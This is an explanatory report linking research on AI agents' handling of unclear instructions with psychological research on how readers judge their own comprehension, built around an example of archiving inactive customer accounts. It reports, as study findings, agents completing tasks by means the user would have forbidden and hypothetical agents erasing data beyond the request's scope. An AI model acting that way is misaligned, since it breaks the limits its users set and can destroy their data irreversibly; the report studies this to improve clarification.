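# Whether AI systems can judge if they have understood an instruction before acting

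## Understanding an instruction, and judging whether one has

People now give AI systems work in ordinary language, which leaves out a good deal that the system has to supply. A system that supplies the wrong thing can do the wrong task competently, with no error message and an orderly final report. Two research literatures bear on whether it can tell beforehand that its reading is doubtful. Psychologists have long studied how well people judge their own understanding of a text, under the name metacomprehension. Computer scientists have more recently begun to test what AI systems do with unclear instructions.

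The systems discussed here are language models, which are programs trained on text. A language model computes which word or fragment of a word plausibly comes next, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or a database. At each step it gets back the result of its last action, writes out its reasoning and chooses the next action. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that this makes small early errors serious, since a misread request can affect all the later steps and lead the agent to confidently produce a wrong result.

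Suppose a manager at an online shop asks an agent with access to the customer database to "archive the inactive customer accounts." "Inactive" may mean no login for 90 days, or it may mean no purchase for a year. A customer who logs in every week but last bought something two years ago is inactive only by the purchase rule, while one who bought a sofa five months ago and has not logged in since is inactive only by the login rule. "Archive" is also ambiguous. In some systems, archiving moves an account to a separate table, and one command restores it. In others, it permanently erases the customer's data. The agent may well be able to write a flawless query for any of these versions, but that doesn't help it find out which one the manager wants.

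### What counts as understanding

Whether a program really understands anything is debatable, so this report counts a system as having understood an instruction if it picks the action the person intended, including in cases the wording does not mention. Those cases are included to catch lucky guesses. Suppose the manager wants to clear out customers who have left, and has the 90-day rule in mind. The agent then finds a customer who has not logged in for four months but has paid for a subscription until next March. An agent that understands the manager's aim will leave that account alone, or at least set it aside, while an agent that has only guessed the right rule will archive it with the others.

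Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, defines the corresponding failure. A misunderstanding is a divergence between the meaning a speaker sought to communicate, M, and the meaning the listener reconstructed, M̂, and it counts as one when

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

where d measures how far apart the two meanings are and τ is the point at which the difference becomes material. Abbaschian puts that point where the listener would act differently, take on a different commitment or draw a different conclusion. If every account in the shop's database that fails the login rule also fails the purchase rule, and the other way round, the two readings of "inactive" archive the same accounts and the doubt is idle. Since Abbaschian gives no numerical form for d or τ, the formula states a criterion and is not something one could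 compute.

Other failures can leave the database in the same wrong state. The agent may understand the 90-day rule but lack a fact it needs, because the database holds no login dates. It may lack the skill and write a query that skips every account older than the last software update. Or it may understand the instruction and do something else. Abbaschian treats the human version, in which someone correctly understands a message and then rejects it, as disagreement and excludes it from the taxonomy. Explaining what was meant is a practical way to tell these cases apart, because it corrects a misunderstanding but not a missing fact, a faulty query or a refusal.

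Matsnev makes a similar distinction within an agent's self-reports. Existing methods that simply ask an agent for its confidence get one number per step, and that number can be low for two reasons. The agent may be choosing among near-identical products, in which case it should proceed with care. Or the user may have written "find me a shirt" without a colour or a size, in which case it should ask. Matsnev therefore has the agent report two numbers, its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request.

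Doubt about a request also fits badly into the usual division of uncertainty in machine learning, between what more knowledge could reduce (epistemic uncertainty) and what nothing could reduce (aleatoric uncertainty). Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division breaks down once a system converses with its user, because the uncertainty in an unclear question looks irreducible when the system may only answer but becomes reducible when it may ask back. For example, further training would not tell the agent which rule this particular manager had in mind, but the manager could tell it in one sentence.

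In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents perform when an instruction does not fully explain what was meant. They wrote each of 48 tasks in a complete version and six defective ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The intended task and the scoring were the same for every version, so the drop in performance from the complete version to a defective one measures the effect of the gap, while failures on the complete version have some other cause. They ran five models in four harnesses (a harness is the surrounding program that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs, and scored separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the constraints.

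Unclear or missing constraints lowered the agents' completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points, but lowered their compliance by 73 points. The agents finished the work by means the person would have forbidden. Some of this is hardly their fault, because the scoring includes restrictions that nobody had told them about. It is still a failure to understand by the test above, since understanding depends on the information in the instruction as well as on the reader. When goals were unclear, completion fell by 57.2 points, but this result needs more caution because it includes agents that stopped to ask a question and never got a reply. Those agents had not necessarily misunderstood anything.

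### Four kinds of gap

The most obvious gap is missing information. An underspecified instruction omits something needed to carry it out as intended, as when the manager writes "archive the accounts on the list" but attaches no list. *LHAW* (2026) sorts such omissions into goal, constraint, input and context, based on how agents failed on 33 tasks. When the expected output was missing, agents produced results that were correct under some interpretation but not what the user needed. When context was missing, they systematically made wrong assumptions. In the accounts example, the missing context includes whether archiving can be undone. An agent may still be able to find out what an instruction omits, in this case from the database's documentation.

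An instruction is ambiguous when its wording fits two or more readings that call for different actions, as "inactive" does here. Abbaschian's example is the runway collision at Tenerife on 27 March 1977, which killed 583 people. In fog, a captain radioed that his aircraft was "at takeoff", meaning that it had begun its takeoff roll, but the controller took him to mean that it was waiting at the takeoff position. Each had a complete and sensible meaning in mind, so neither had a reason to look for another. Missing information, such as a missing list, may be easier to notice than ambiguity, but Huang and colleagues found that it lowered agents' success more, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints.

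An agent that guesses can also make more than one kind of error. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that operate software systems, scores acting on the wrong target separately from acting beyond the scope of the request. Archiving the customer who browses every week would be a wrong target if the manager meant the login rule. Erasing the right customers' data would exceed the scope if the manager only wanted their records set aside. The first error comes from doubt about "inactive" and the second from doubt about "archive", so an agent that settles one doubt can still make the other error.

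A contradictory instruction asks for things that cannot both be done, such as "Archive the inactive accounts today, and change nothing in the database before Friday's audit." More detail about either request would not resolve the conflict. The manager has to give one of them up, and an agent that carries out the easier one without saying so has made that decision for the manager.

The remaining gap arises when speakers have not yet settled what they want. Abbaschian's taxonomy, which draws eleven kinds of misunderstanding from nine fields of research, lists this one first and illustrates it with an invented case. A manager asks a colleague to "look into" the Henderson account by Friday, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this is not what was needed, but cannot say what was. Over two further exchanges, the request becomes a call to the client and then a short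 summary for a meeting. More careful wording at the start would not have helped because, as Abbaschian puts it, "there was not yet a message to word". The sign of this gap is that the speaker, when asked directly, has no answer. Abbaschian calls it Intent Underspecification, a term easily confused with "underspecified instruction", whose author may know exactly what is wanted but have left part of it out.

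A clarifying question is the obvious remedy for an unclear instruction, but it works only if the person who gave the instruction had something definite in mind. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the neutral tone of the draft, and cannot say what tone would be better. The user realizes that they want something emotionally restrained but personally revealing only after seeing one version that is too intimate and another that is too distant.

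Kim and colleagues told a Llama model to help simulated users find out what they wanted. It mostly asked questions, and the share of intentions it uncovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6 to 40.0 percent. A Qwen model with the same instructions offered concrete options, and its share in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0 percent. Open questions failed partly because the researchers had designed the simulated users to be unable to put into words what they had not yet discovered. They also trained models to offer options when intentions were unclear, and in a study with 75 human writers, people using these models were more satisfied and finished sooner. If the shop manager has never thought about what "inactive" should mean, showing two short lists of the accounts affected may help more than asking "which definition do you mean?"

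### Monitoring and control

The definition of misunderstanding does not depend on how sure the listener feels. Abbaschian notes that someone unsure which of several readings is right may still act on the intended one, and that someone else may be quite certain of the wrong one. So whether an agent has understood, whether it can tell, and what it then does about it are three separate questions.

The standard vocabulary for judging one's own understanding comes from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide mental processes into an object-level, where remembering or reading happens, and a meta-level, which holds a model of what the object-level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control runs the other way, with the meta-level starting, continuing or stopping something at the object-level. For a reader, monitoring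 means judging how well one has understood, and control means acting on that judgment, such as by rereading, asking or going ahead.

Nelson and Narens stress that monitoring and control are logically independent, because giving an order yields no information about the state of the thing ordered. They describe one mechanism that acts without feedback and another that observes but cannot intervene. AI agents can also show one without the other. An agent that writes in its reasoning that "inactive" is unclear and then archives the accounts anyway is monitoring without control. An agent that asks the user a question before every task, whether or not the task is clear, is exercising control without monitoring. A clarifying question on its own is therefore poor evidence that the agent noticed anything unclear.

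Matsnev's method shows how monitoring and control are connected. At each step, the agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1. If the rating reaches a fixed threshold, the program replaces the agent's chosen action with a request for clarification. Rating the uncertainty is monitoring, and comparing the rating with the threshold is control. The program always makes the comparison correctly, but any error in the rating carries over into the decision. People have the same problem. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students were told to study each item until they were sure they could recall it. When tested afterward, they recalled 49 percent.

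Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers trusted what they saw through their telescopes, whereas a student of optics examines the telescope itself to learn where its image is accurate and where it is distorted. Nelson and Narens recommend treating people's reports about themselves as the student of optics would, as data from an imperfect instrument to compare with actual performance. This approach suits language models at least as well. A model's statement "I have understood the request" is output like any other, and it is informative to the extent that it correlates with actual understanding.

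### Measuring the judgment

To compare judgments with performance, psychologists give people several texts, have them rate how well they understood each one, and then test them. Relative accuracy is how well the ratings rank the better understood texts above the worse understood ones. The usual index is the Goodman-Kruskal gamma. Take every possible pair of texts. A pair is concordant if the text with the higher rating also has the higher test score, and discordant if it has the lower one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

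gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

It runs from −1, a perfectly reversed ranking, through 0 to +1, a perfect one. Here is a reader with four texts:

| Text | Rating of own understanding | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

Four texts make six pairs. Texts 1 and 2 form a discordant pair, since the reader rated text 1 higher but did better on text 2, and the same is true of texts 3 and 4. The other four pairs are concordant. So C = 4, D = 2, and gamma = (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or about 0.33.

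*New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) offers a more intuitive way to interpret gamma. If there are no ties, gamma equals 2V − 1, where V is the proportion of concordant pairs, so a gamma of 0.33 means the reader put two out of three pairs in the right order. That is slightly better than the 0.25 to 0.27 that *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives as typical of readers. When the outcome is either success or failure, V is the chance that a randomly drawn success had a higher rating than a randomly drawn failure. Studies of language models generally report V as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

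Gamma's weakness is that it ignores ties, so a judge appears better when confidence is sorted into fewer levels. Higham and Higham show this with an invented set of 50 predictions. Gamma is 0.904 when the predictions are sorted into ten levels of confidence, 0.915 with five levels, and 0.932 with two. This matters for any person or model that answers only in round numbers.

Gamma depends only on order, so it does not reflect errors in level. Absolute accuracy is how close the level of judged understanding is to the level of actual understanding, and a consistent error in one direction is called bias. Suppose a reader expects to score 95, 90, 85 and 80 percent on four tests but scores 40, 30, 20 and 10. The order is perfect, so gamma is 1, but the average expectation is 87.5 percent and the average result is 25, a bias of 62.5 points. If another reader expects 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent on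 the same tests and gets the same results, that reader has no bias and a gamma of −1.

In real data, too, one kind of accuracy can improve while the other worsens. Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk?*, paid people up to five cents for each accurate prediction of whether they would remember a word. The payment slightly improved the ranking in one experiment but not in a second. In both, it raised predictions overall, making people markedly overconfident.

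Whether an agent needs calibrated confidence or only a good ranking depends on what it has to decide. If it has fifty instructions and may ask about only one, a good ranking is enough to pick the most doubtful. An agent with a single instruction about customer accounts has nothing to rank it against, so it has to compare its confidence with a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm wrongly archiving accounts would do compared with asking an unnecessary question. If the agent reports between 88 and 99 percent confidence on everything, a rule to ask below 80 percent never takes effect, even if the agent ranks instructions perfectly. Someone who knows about this bias can correct for it by raising the threshold to 95 percent. With a gamma near zero, however, no threshold would separate the instructions the agent has understood from the ones it has not.

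## Why readers misjudge what they have understood

Readers are only slightly better than chance at ranking how well they have understood different texts. Experiments on this date back to Maki and Berry (1984) and Glenberg and Epstein (1985). *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension* (Wiley, Griffin and Thiede, 2005) describes Glenberg and Epstein's version, which became the model for later work. Participants read 15 texts, rated how well they had understood each one, and took a test on each. The researchers then correlated each participant's ratings with their test scores across the texts. This correlation measures relative accuracy, so a participant's overall confidence does not affect it.

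*Poor Metacomprehension Accuracy as a Result of Inappropriate Cue Use* (Thiede, Griffin and colleagues, 2010) describes a typical later version. College students read five texts of 600 to 800 words on a screen. After finishing all five, they saw each title again and rated their understanding of that text from 1 (very poorly) to 7 (very well). They then answered ten multiple-choice questions per text, which required inference or application rather than memory of details.

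Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, pooled 94 such studies, with 145 separate groups of readers, and found an average correlation of 0.24 (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26). If this is treated as a gamma without ties, a reader puts about 62 of every 100 pairs of texts in the right order, where guessing would get 50. Maki's laboratory had earlier found an average of 0.27 over 25 studies. In a later meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (2022), Yang, Zhao and colleagues also call learners "strikingly poor" at monitoring what they learn from texts.

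The narrow interval describes the average, but groups of readers differ a good deal. Prinz said in an interview, *Self-regulated learning* (Hoffmann, 2021), that university students did better than schoolchildren. *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of only 0.10 for 255 Dutch sixth-graders.

People judge some other kinds of learning more accurately than their understanding of a text. When they study pairs of words and predict which ones they will remember, the correlation between their predictions and what they recall can reach 0.93, according to Wiley and colleagues. So the difficulty has something to do with texts, or with what it means to understand one.

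### Judging from cues

The usual explanation is the cue-utilization account, which the psychologist Koriat set out in 1997. On this account, people cannot directly observe their own understanding, so they infer it from cues, much as a driver with a broken fuel gauge might go by the miles since the last fill-up.

Some of the cues readers use to judge their understanding exist before they start reading. *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals* lists interest in the topic, familiarity with it and belief in one's own ability as heuristic cues. A history enthusiast could use these to judge how well they understand a text on the French Revolution without opening it. Other cues come only from reading, such as how easy the sentences were to read or how much comes to mind afterwards. These relate to the particular text, but they can also mislead. Prinz told Hoffmann that people tend to think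 shorter texts are easier to understand, and that readers in a good mood tend to overestimate how much they have understood.

A cue is only as good as its link to what the test measures. Suppose a reader's ratings correlate with some cue at a, and the cue correlates with the test scores at b. If ratings and scores have nothing in common except that cue, then

relative accuracy = a × b

If a reader follows a cue closely (a = 0.8) but the cue is only loosely tied to the test (b = 0.3), the accuracy of their judgment is 0.24, the average in the meta-analysis. Engelen and colleagues call the first link cue utilization and the second cue diagnosticity. Following the same cue perfectly would raise accuracy only to 0.3, which is why trying harder may not help much. This example is simplified, since real readers combine several cues.

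This also suggests why word pairs are so much easier to judge. To predict whether they will remember a word's partner, people can try to recall it now, which is nearly the same task as the test. Readers can similarly check how much of a text they recall, but whether this is a good cue to their understanding depends on what kind of memory they are using.

### One instruction at three levels

Most researchers rely on Kintsch's theory of comprehension, in which a reader represents a text at several levels at once. The surface level holds the exact words. The textbase holds the ideas the words express, with only small inferences such as what a pronoun refers to. The situation model connects these ideas with one another and with what the reader already knows, to represent the situation the text describes. Wiley and colleagues identify understanding with the situation model, because readers need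 it to use the information in a new case.

Suppose the shop manager writes to a new employee, "Archive the inactive accounts before you send the newsletter." The newsletter goes to every account in the main table, and the manager wants to stop writing to customers who have left.

| Level | What it holds here | A question it is enough to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | The exact words in their order | Did the manager write "inactive" or "dormant"? |
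| Textbase | Two actions, which accounts to archive, and which action comes first | What has to happen before the newsletter goes out? |
| Situation model | Archiving takes customers who have left off the mailing list | Should a customer who left in the spring get the newsletter? |

Suppose the employee takes archiving to mean making a backup, in case the mailing damages the data. She copies the inactive accounts to another table, leaves the originals where they are, and sends the newsletter to everybody. If someone had asked her beforehand whether the instruction was clear, she would have had good reason to say yes. It contained no difficult terms, she read it easily, and she could repeat it word for word or put it in her own words ("first archive the inactive ones, then do the mailing"). Her recall was fluent because her surface and textbase levels were correct, and they would have been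 the same if she had understood the purpose of archiving. Asking her to repeat the instruction would therefore not have exposed the mistake, but asking what should happen to the customer who left in the spring probably would have.

Recall is not always a poor guide to understanding. Wiley and colleagues point out that in a simple text with few implied relations, the textbase and the situation model nearly coincide, so remembering the text is almost the same as understanding it. The instruction "Delete row 14" is nearly that simple. The two levels differ more when the reader has to work out how the parts of a text are connected, as with an instruction that depends on an unstated purpose.

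### What readers say they go by

Before 2010, researchers mostly used correlations and the effects of changing the task to infer which cues people used, but Thiede and colleagues asked students directly. Of the 106 students with complete data, 74 came from an introductory psychology course and 32 from a remedial reading course, which the university required for students with low scores on an admissions test. After rating their five texts, the students typed an answer to an open question about why they had given high or low ratings. The computer then showed them the titles of one text they had rated high and one they had rated low, and they compared the two.

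Most students said they judged their understanding by how much of the text they could recall. Few mentioned anything related to comprehension, such as whether they could explain the text to themselves. The remedial students named surface-related cues more often than the others and judged their understanding less accurately. The cue account predicts this pattern, but the two groups also differed in reading ability, so the difference in cues may not have caused the difference in accuracy.

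A more informative comparison used the same students in three sessions: one without summaries, one in which they summarized each text right after reading it, and one in which they summarized it after a delay. Judging their understanding by how much they could recall was associated with accuracy only in the session with delayed summaries. So a student who reports relying on recall may be describing a good cue or a bad one. Thiede and colleagues' explanation is that soon after reading, people can still recall a text from its wording rather than its meaning.

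Jaeger and Wiley (2014) also collected self-reports, as summarized in Brasfield's *A Metacomprehension Study* (2024). Readers who judged their understanding by comprehension-based cues, such as whether they had made connections while reading, ranked it more accurately than readers who used other cues, such as familiarity with the topic. In the same study, students whose text came with decorative images judged their understanding less accurately than students whose text came with conceptual ones, according to Tes' *Research corner*. A decorative picture may make a page feel easier or more interesting without making the process it describes any clearer, which would give readers another cue unrelated to how they do on the test.

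All these self-reports rely on introspection, and people who cannot tell how well they have understood a text may also be unable to tell what they based their judgment on. A student may write "I could remember a lot" because it sounds like a sensible reason. The reports still have some value because they predict accuracy, which arbitrary reasons would not do.

### Why knowing the subject does not help

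In 2009, Griffin and colleagues gave people several texts about baseball to test whether experts judge their understanding better than novices do. Brasfield reports that knowledge of baseball was associated with better absolute accuracy but had no detectable relation to relative accuracy.

The cue account explains how readers can predict their overall scores fairly well but still fail to rank the texts by how well they understood them. People who know a lot about baseball tend to learn more from texts about it, so a fan who expects high scores is likely to get them. But familiarity with baseball is the same for every text in the set, so it gives the fan no reason to rate the text on pitching above the text on base running.

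If this is right, familiarity should become useful once the texts come from different subjects. Glenberg and Epstein (1987), in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, had students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read 16 texts from both fields. Across the two fields, the students' confidence tracked their performance well. Within a field, the more expert students were, the less accurately their confidence predicted which inferences they could verify. Glenberg and Epstein suggest that students judged their understanding by whether they thought of themselves as knowing physics or music, instead of by the text they had just read. The baseball study found neither this harm nor any benefit from expertise.

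Teachers have the same problem judging their pupils. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgments and pupils' achievement, so teachers can tell strong pupils from weak ones fairly well. Engelen and colleagues instead asked 14 teachers which of six texts each pupil had understood better. The average correlation was −0.02, even though the teachers had taught their classes for nine months on average. Knowing that a pupil reads well doesn't help a teacher judge which texts that pupil understood better.

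People reading instructions in a familiar job may have good reason to be confident overall, because they have years of experience. But they cannot tell from that experience which of today's instructions they have misread.

### Testing the account

The cue account risks explaining any result, because accurate judgments can always be attributed to good cues and inaccurate ones to bad cues. To be testable, it has to predict accuracy from something other than accuracy.

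If readers go mainly by their memory of a text, their judgments of understanding should predict scores on a memory test better than scores on a test of inferences. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede tested readers both ways in *The effects of comprehension-test expectancies on metacomprehension accuracy*. Some readers expected a memory test, and others were not told what kind of test would follow. In both groups, the judgments predicted the memory test better. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the account, because the readers, texts and judgments were the same and only the test differed. It also makes the low average accuracy look less bad, since many readers seem to be judging passably how much they remember, although they were asked how well they understood.

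*How sure am I?*, a study of school students, describes a competing explanation called the poor comprehension theory, which holds that readers who fail to build a coherent representation of a text also lack the internal feedback they would need to notice the failure. This fits the remedial students and the employee with the newsletter, who had no way to feel that a purpose was missing. But it implies that people who understand or learn more should also be better monitors, which the baseball study did not find. Hu and colleagues (2025) even found that stronger learners monitored their memory less accurately, because they remembered more items that they had expected to forget. Poor comprehension may well deprive readers of good cues, but people who comprehend well can also misjudge their understanding by relying on misleading cues.

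Some of the inaccuracy may also come from the tests. In the original Glenberg studies, participants judged a single statement about each text as true or false, so someone who had understood nothing would still be right half the time. Wiley and colleagues examined 14 of the texts, which many later experiments reused, and found that only six explained a process or built a logical argument. One of the others argued against capital punishment because wrongful executions cannot be compensated. The test statement for that text was about artificial limbs and surgical amputation. A participant who understood the argument perfectly but did not regard an artificial limb as compensation for a lost one could get this wrong. *Metacomprehension*, a review of more than two decades of research, also argues that the most common method may lower the accuracy it is supposed to measure.

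The effect of unreliable tests can be estimated. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from chance, and for ordinary correlations

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of test)

Engelen and colleagues report how consistently the five questions on each text measured the same thing, a common estimate of reliability. The values ranged from 0.24 to 0.45 and averaged 0.36. At that average, even a perfect judge whose ratings contained no chance error would reach a correlation of only √0.36 = 0.6, and a true correlation of 0.40 would show up as 0.24. These estimates are rough because the consistency values compare pupils on one text, while relative accuracy compares texts within one pupil. The small number of texts also makes each reader's gamma coarse. Five texts make only ten pairs, so without ties, getting one more pair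 right raises gamma by 0.2. These jumps largely cancel out over many readers, whereas unreliable tests pull the average itself toward zero.

Bad tests cannot fully explain the low accuracy, however. The same correction raises the sixth-graders' accuracy only from 0.10 to about 0.17. Thiede and colleagues also report that adults' accuracy rose from 0.27 to about 0.60 when they listed keywords or wrote summaries some time after reading. It could not have risen that far if the tests had capped it near 0.27.

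People do not always misjudge what a text has taught them. In three experiments, *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) compared people who read an introduction to natural selection with people who read an unrelated text. Reading the introduction raised confidence in line with the knowledge gained. This result is consistent with the poor rankings in the other studies because it concerns the level of confidence on a single topic. The researchers also tried to influence people's confidence. Warning them that the topic was complex had no effect, but testing them before reading, with feedback on what they knew, improved the match between confidence and knowledge. Unlike the general warning, the test result gave each reader a cue about their own knowledge.

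## How delayed keywords and similar exercises improve the judgment

If readers misjudge their understanding because they rely on poor cues, an exercise that gives them better cues should make their judgments more accurate, even if it teaches them nothing about the text. In the best-known exercise, which takes only a few minutes, readers finish a text, read several others, and then write down five keywords that describe what the first one was about.

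### Five keywords per text

Before this research, it was unclear whether judging one's own learning accurately was useful. Begg and colleagues had concluded in 1992 that it contributed nothing valuable to memory, but they had fixed the study time for every item, so their participants could not act on their judgments. In 2003, Thiede, Anderson and Therriault let students decide what to study again in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*.

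The 66 students each read six encyclopedia texts of roughly 1,100 to 1,600 words, on topics such as alcohol and sleep, intelligence tests, and naval warfare in the Second World War. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of 22. The delayed-keyword group read all six texts, then saw the titles one at a time and wrote five keywords for each text. The immediate-keyword group wrote five keywords for each text right after reading it. The no-keyword group only read. The students received no training, only an example of what they might write for a text on the Titanic, which was "iceberg", "shipwreck" and "tragedy".

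After all the reading and writing, the students rated how well they had understood each text, from 1 to 7, and answered six questions about each. Half of the questions asked for details and half required an inference. For a practice text about Norse settlers, the detail question asked which of four places the Norse had settled first. The inference question asked which modern group most resembles the chieftainships of the Viking period (the answer was urban gangs). The students then learned their total score but not their scores on individual texts. They chose which texts to reread, with no limit on the number, and took a second test with the old questions and six new ones per text.

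In all three groups, the ratings predicted the first test better than chance. The predictions were much more accurate in the delayed-keyword group, whose relative accuracy was as high as any that researchers had reported for texts. The three groups did about equally well on the first test, so the delayed keywords had helped students tell which texts they understood without helping them understand the texts better.

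This made a difference when the students chose what to reread. The gamma in the table is the correlation between a student's ratings and choices. It would be −1 for someone who always preferred a lower-rated text to a higher-rated one. The other columns give the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Group | Gamma, rating and choice | First test, chosen texts | First test, other texts | Second test, chosen texts | Second test, other texts |
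|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed keywords | −0.79 | 27 | 78 | 71 | 67 |
| Immediate keywords | −0.35 | 43 | 49 | 51 | 46 |
| No keywords | −0.36 | 44 | 55 | 57 | 60 |

Students who had written delayed keywords chose to reread the texts they had done badly on. Their scores on those texts were 51 percentage points lower than on the texts they did not choose. In the other groups the gap was only 6 and 11 points, so those students spent much of their rereading on texts they already understood about as well as the rest. On the second test, the delayed-keyword group answered 69 percent of the old questions and 66 percent of the new ones correctly, compared with 53 and 51 percent for the immediate-keyword group and 56 and 55 percent for the no-keyword group. The number of texts chosen, between two and three on average, did not differ reliably between the groups, so rereading more texts does not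 explain the delayed-keyword group's higher scores.

Rereading probably caused only part of the rise from 27 to 71 percent. When people pick out the texts they scored worst on, some of those low scores are due to bad luck and would rise anyway. Similarly, good luck on the first test may partly explain why scores on the other texts fell from 78 to 67 percent. The higher total on the second test is not affected by this problem.

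The gammas measure how closely students followed their own ratings, whether or not the ratings were right. Since the students made their choices after the first test, someone who had rated a text highly and then struggled with its questions had good reason to ignore the rating. The test scores suggest that this doesn't explain the weaker correlations in the other two groups, because students correcting their ratings would have chosen the texts they had done badly on.

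### Which delay matters

The two keyword groups differed in more than the time between reading a text and writing about it. In the immediate-keyword group, a student wrote keywords for the first text and then read five more texts before rating it. In the delayed-keyword group, students only wrote keywords for other texts between writing a text's keywords and rating it. They also wrote all their keyword lists one after another, while the immediate-keyword group read a long text between lists. Any of these differences might have produced the result.

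Thiede, Dunlosky and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, separated these delays in two experiments and found that only the delay between reading a text and writing keywords mattered. In two more experiments, they found that ratings did not become more accurate when readers only delayed the rating, thought about the text after a delay, or read a supplied list of keywords; readers had to produce the keywords themselves.

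A more recent experiment also suggests that thinking back silently is not enough. In *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, Hausman and Kubik (2023) had adults read a text about minerals in five short sections. Later, 49 of them rated how well they understood terms from the text, and 52 others did the same after silently recalling each section. The average gamma was 0.16 without the silent recall and 0.21 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants spent only about 20 seconds recalling each section, and Hausman and Kubik suggest that they may have stopped as soon as the material felt familiar. Someone who has to write five keywords cannot stop so easily, and can readily see when the list is incomplete.

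However, this study differed from the 2005 experiments in that its sections were only about 100 words long and all belonged to one text, and its test came a week later and asked for facts stated in that text. The groups were also small enough that the results don't rule out a moderate benefit from silent recall.

### Why late keywords are a better cue

In Thiede, Anderson and Therriault's explanation, much of a text remains active in short-term memory right after reading. The reader can then come up with five keywords about as easily for a text they barely followed as for one they understood well, so the exercise cannot help them rank the texts by how well they understood them. After the reader has read several other texts, most of this has faded and they have to retrieve the keywords from long-term memory, which is much easier for some texts than for others. The test also comes after a delay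 and relies on long-term memory, so the keyword exercise is something like a small rehearsal for it.

Kintsch's levels make this explanation more specific. Memory for a text's wording and its separate ideas fades faster than the situation model, so a reader who produces keywords after a delay relies mainly on the situation model. Questions that require inferences also depend on it. On the cue account, the delay makes the cue a better predictor of test scores. If a reader's ratings correlate with the cue at 0.8 with or without the delay, and the delay raises the cue's correlation with test scores from 0.3 to 0.75, relative accuracy rises from 0.24 to 0.6.

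These two versions differ on whether readers, after a delay, go by how much comes to mind or by whether the main ideas come to mind rather than scattered details. Anderson and Thiede (2008) compared the two possibilities with 87 college students in *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?* They used summaries instead of keywords. Thiede and Anderson had already tried summaries in two experiments in *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*, where the remaining texts filled the delay.

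Judgments were again more accurate only when students delayed writing the summaries. The Learning Scientists, a website on the psychology of studying, reported an accuracy above 0.60 after delayed summaries and 0.30 after immediate ones, no better than with no summary. Students who summarized immediately based their judgments more on the details they could reproduce, while those who summarized later relied more on the gist. Anderson and Thiede take this as support for the situation-model version. It also fits the later finding that relying on recall was associated with accurate judgments only after delayed summaries. The support is still indirect, since nobody can observe which level of memory a student is using.

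If the explanation is right, delayed keywords should be better at exposing an understanding with gaps than one that is complete but wrong. The new employee, for example, mistook archiving the inactive accounts for making a backup before the newsletter went out. Immediately after reading the instruction, she could have written "archive", "inactive" and "newsletter" whatever she thought its purpose was. If she had formed no idea of the purpose, she might have had little to write after an hour of other work, which would have been a useful warning. But because she had formed a coherent idea, "backup", "mailing" and "data loss" would probably have come to her easily an hour later, and she would have felt as sure as before.

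### How other exercises compare

Researchers have since tried several exercises meant to direct readers to their situation model. A meta-analysis pools 28 comparisons of readers who did one of seven such exercises with readers who did none, covering 2,236 school and university students. All the tests required readers to make inferences or apply what they had read. The analysis reports the difference between groups in standard deviations, as Hedges's g, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

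Overall, the exercises improved relative accuracy by g = 0.46 (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.60). The average correlation between judgments and test scores was 0.14 without an exercise and 0.41 with one. If these are treated as gammas without ties, readers correctly ordered 57 of every 100 pairs of texts without an exercise and about 70 with one. The 0.14 average is lower than the usual 0.24, possibly because the analysis left out tests of memory for details, which readers' judgments tend to predict better.

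| Exercise | What the reader does | Effect on relative accuracy | Effect on comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting an inference test | Learns that the questions will require inferences, and sees samples | Large | Small to medium, borderline |
| Delayed diagrams | Completes a diagram of each text after reading all of them | Medium to large | None detected |
| Delayed summaries | Summarizes each text after reading all of them | Medium | None detected |
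| Concept maps | Draws the connections between a text's concepts while reading | Medium, borderline | Medium to large |
| Delayed keywords | Lists keywords for each text after reading all of them | Small to medium | None detected |
| Rereading | Reads each text twice before judging it | Small to medium | None detected |
| Self-explaining | Works out while reading what each part means and how it fits in | Not significant | None detected |

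"Borderline" here means a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The order of the rows is not very reliable. A test comparing the seven exercises found no significant difference among them (p = 0.46). Expecting an inference test did better than keywords and rereading in direct comparisons, but neither difference was significant after correcting for the 21 comparisons made. There are also few studies of each exercise, and about 65 percent of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

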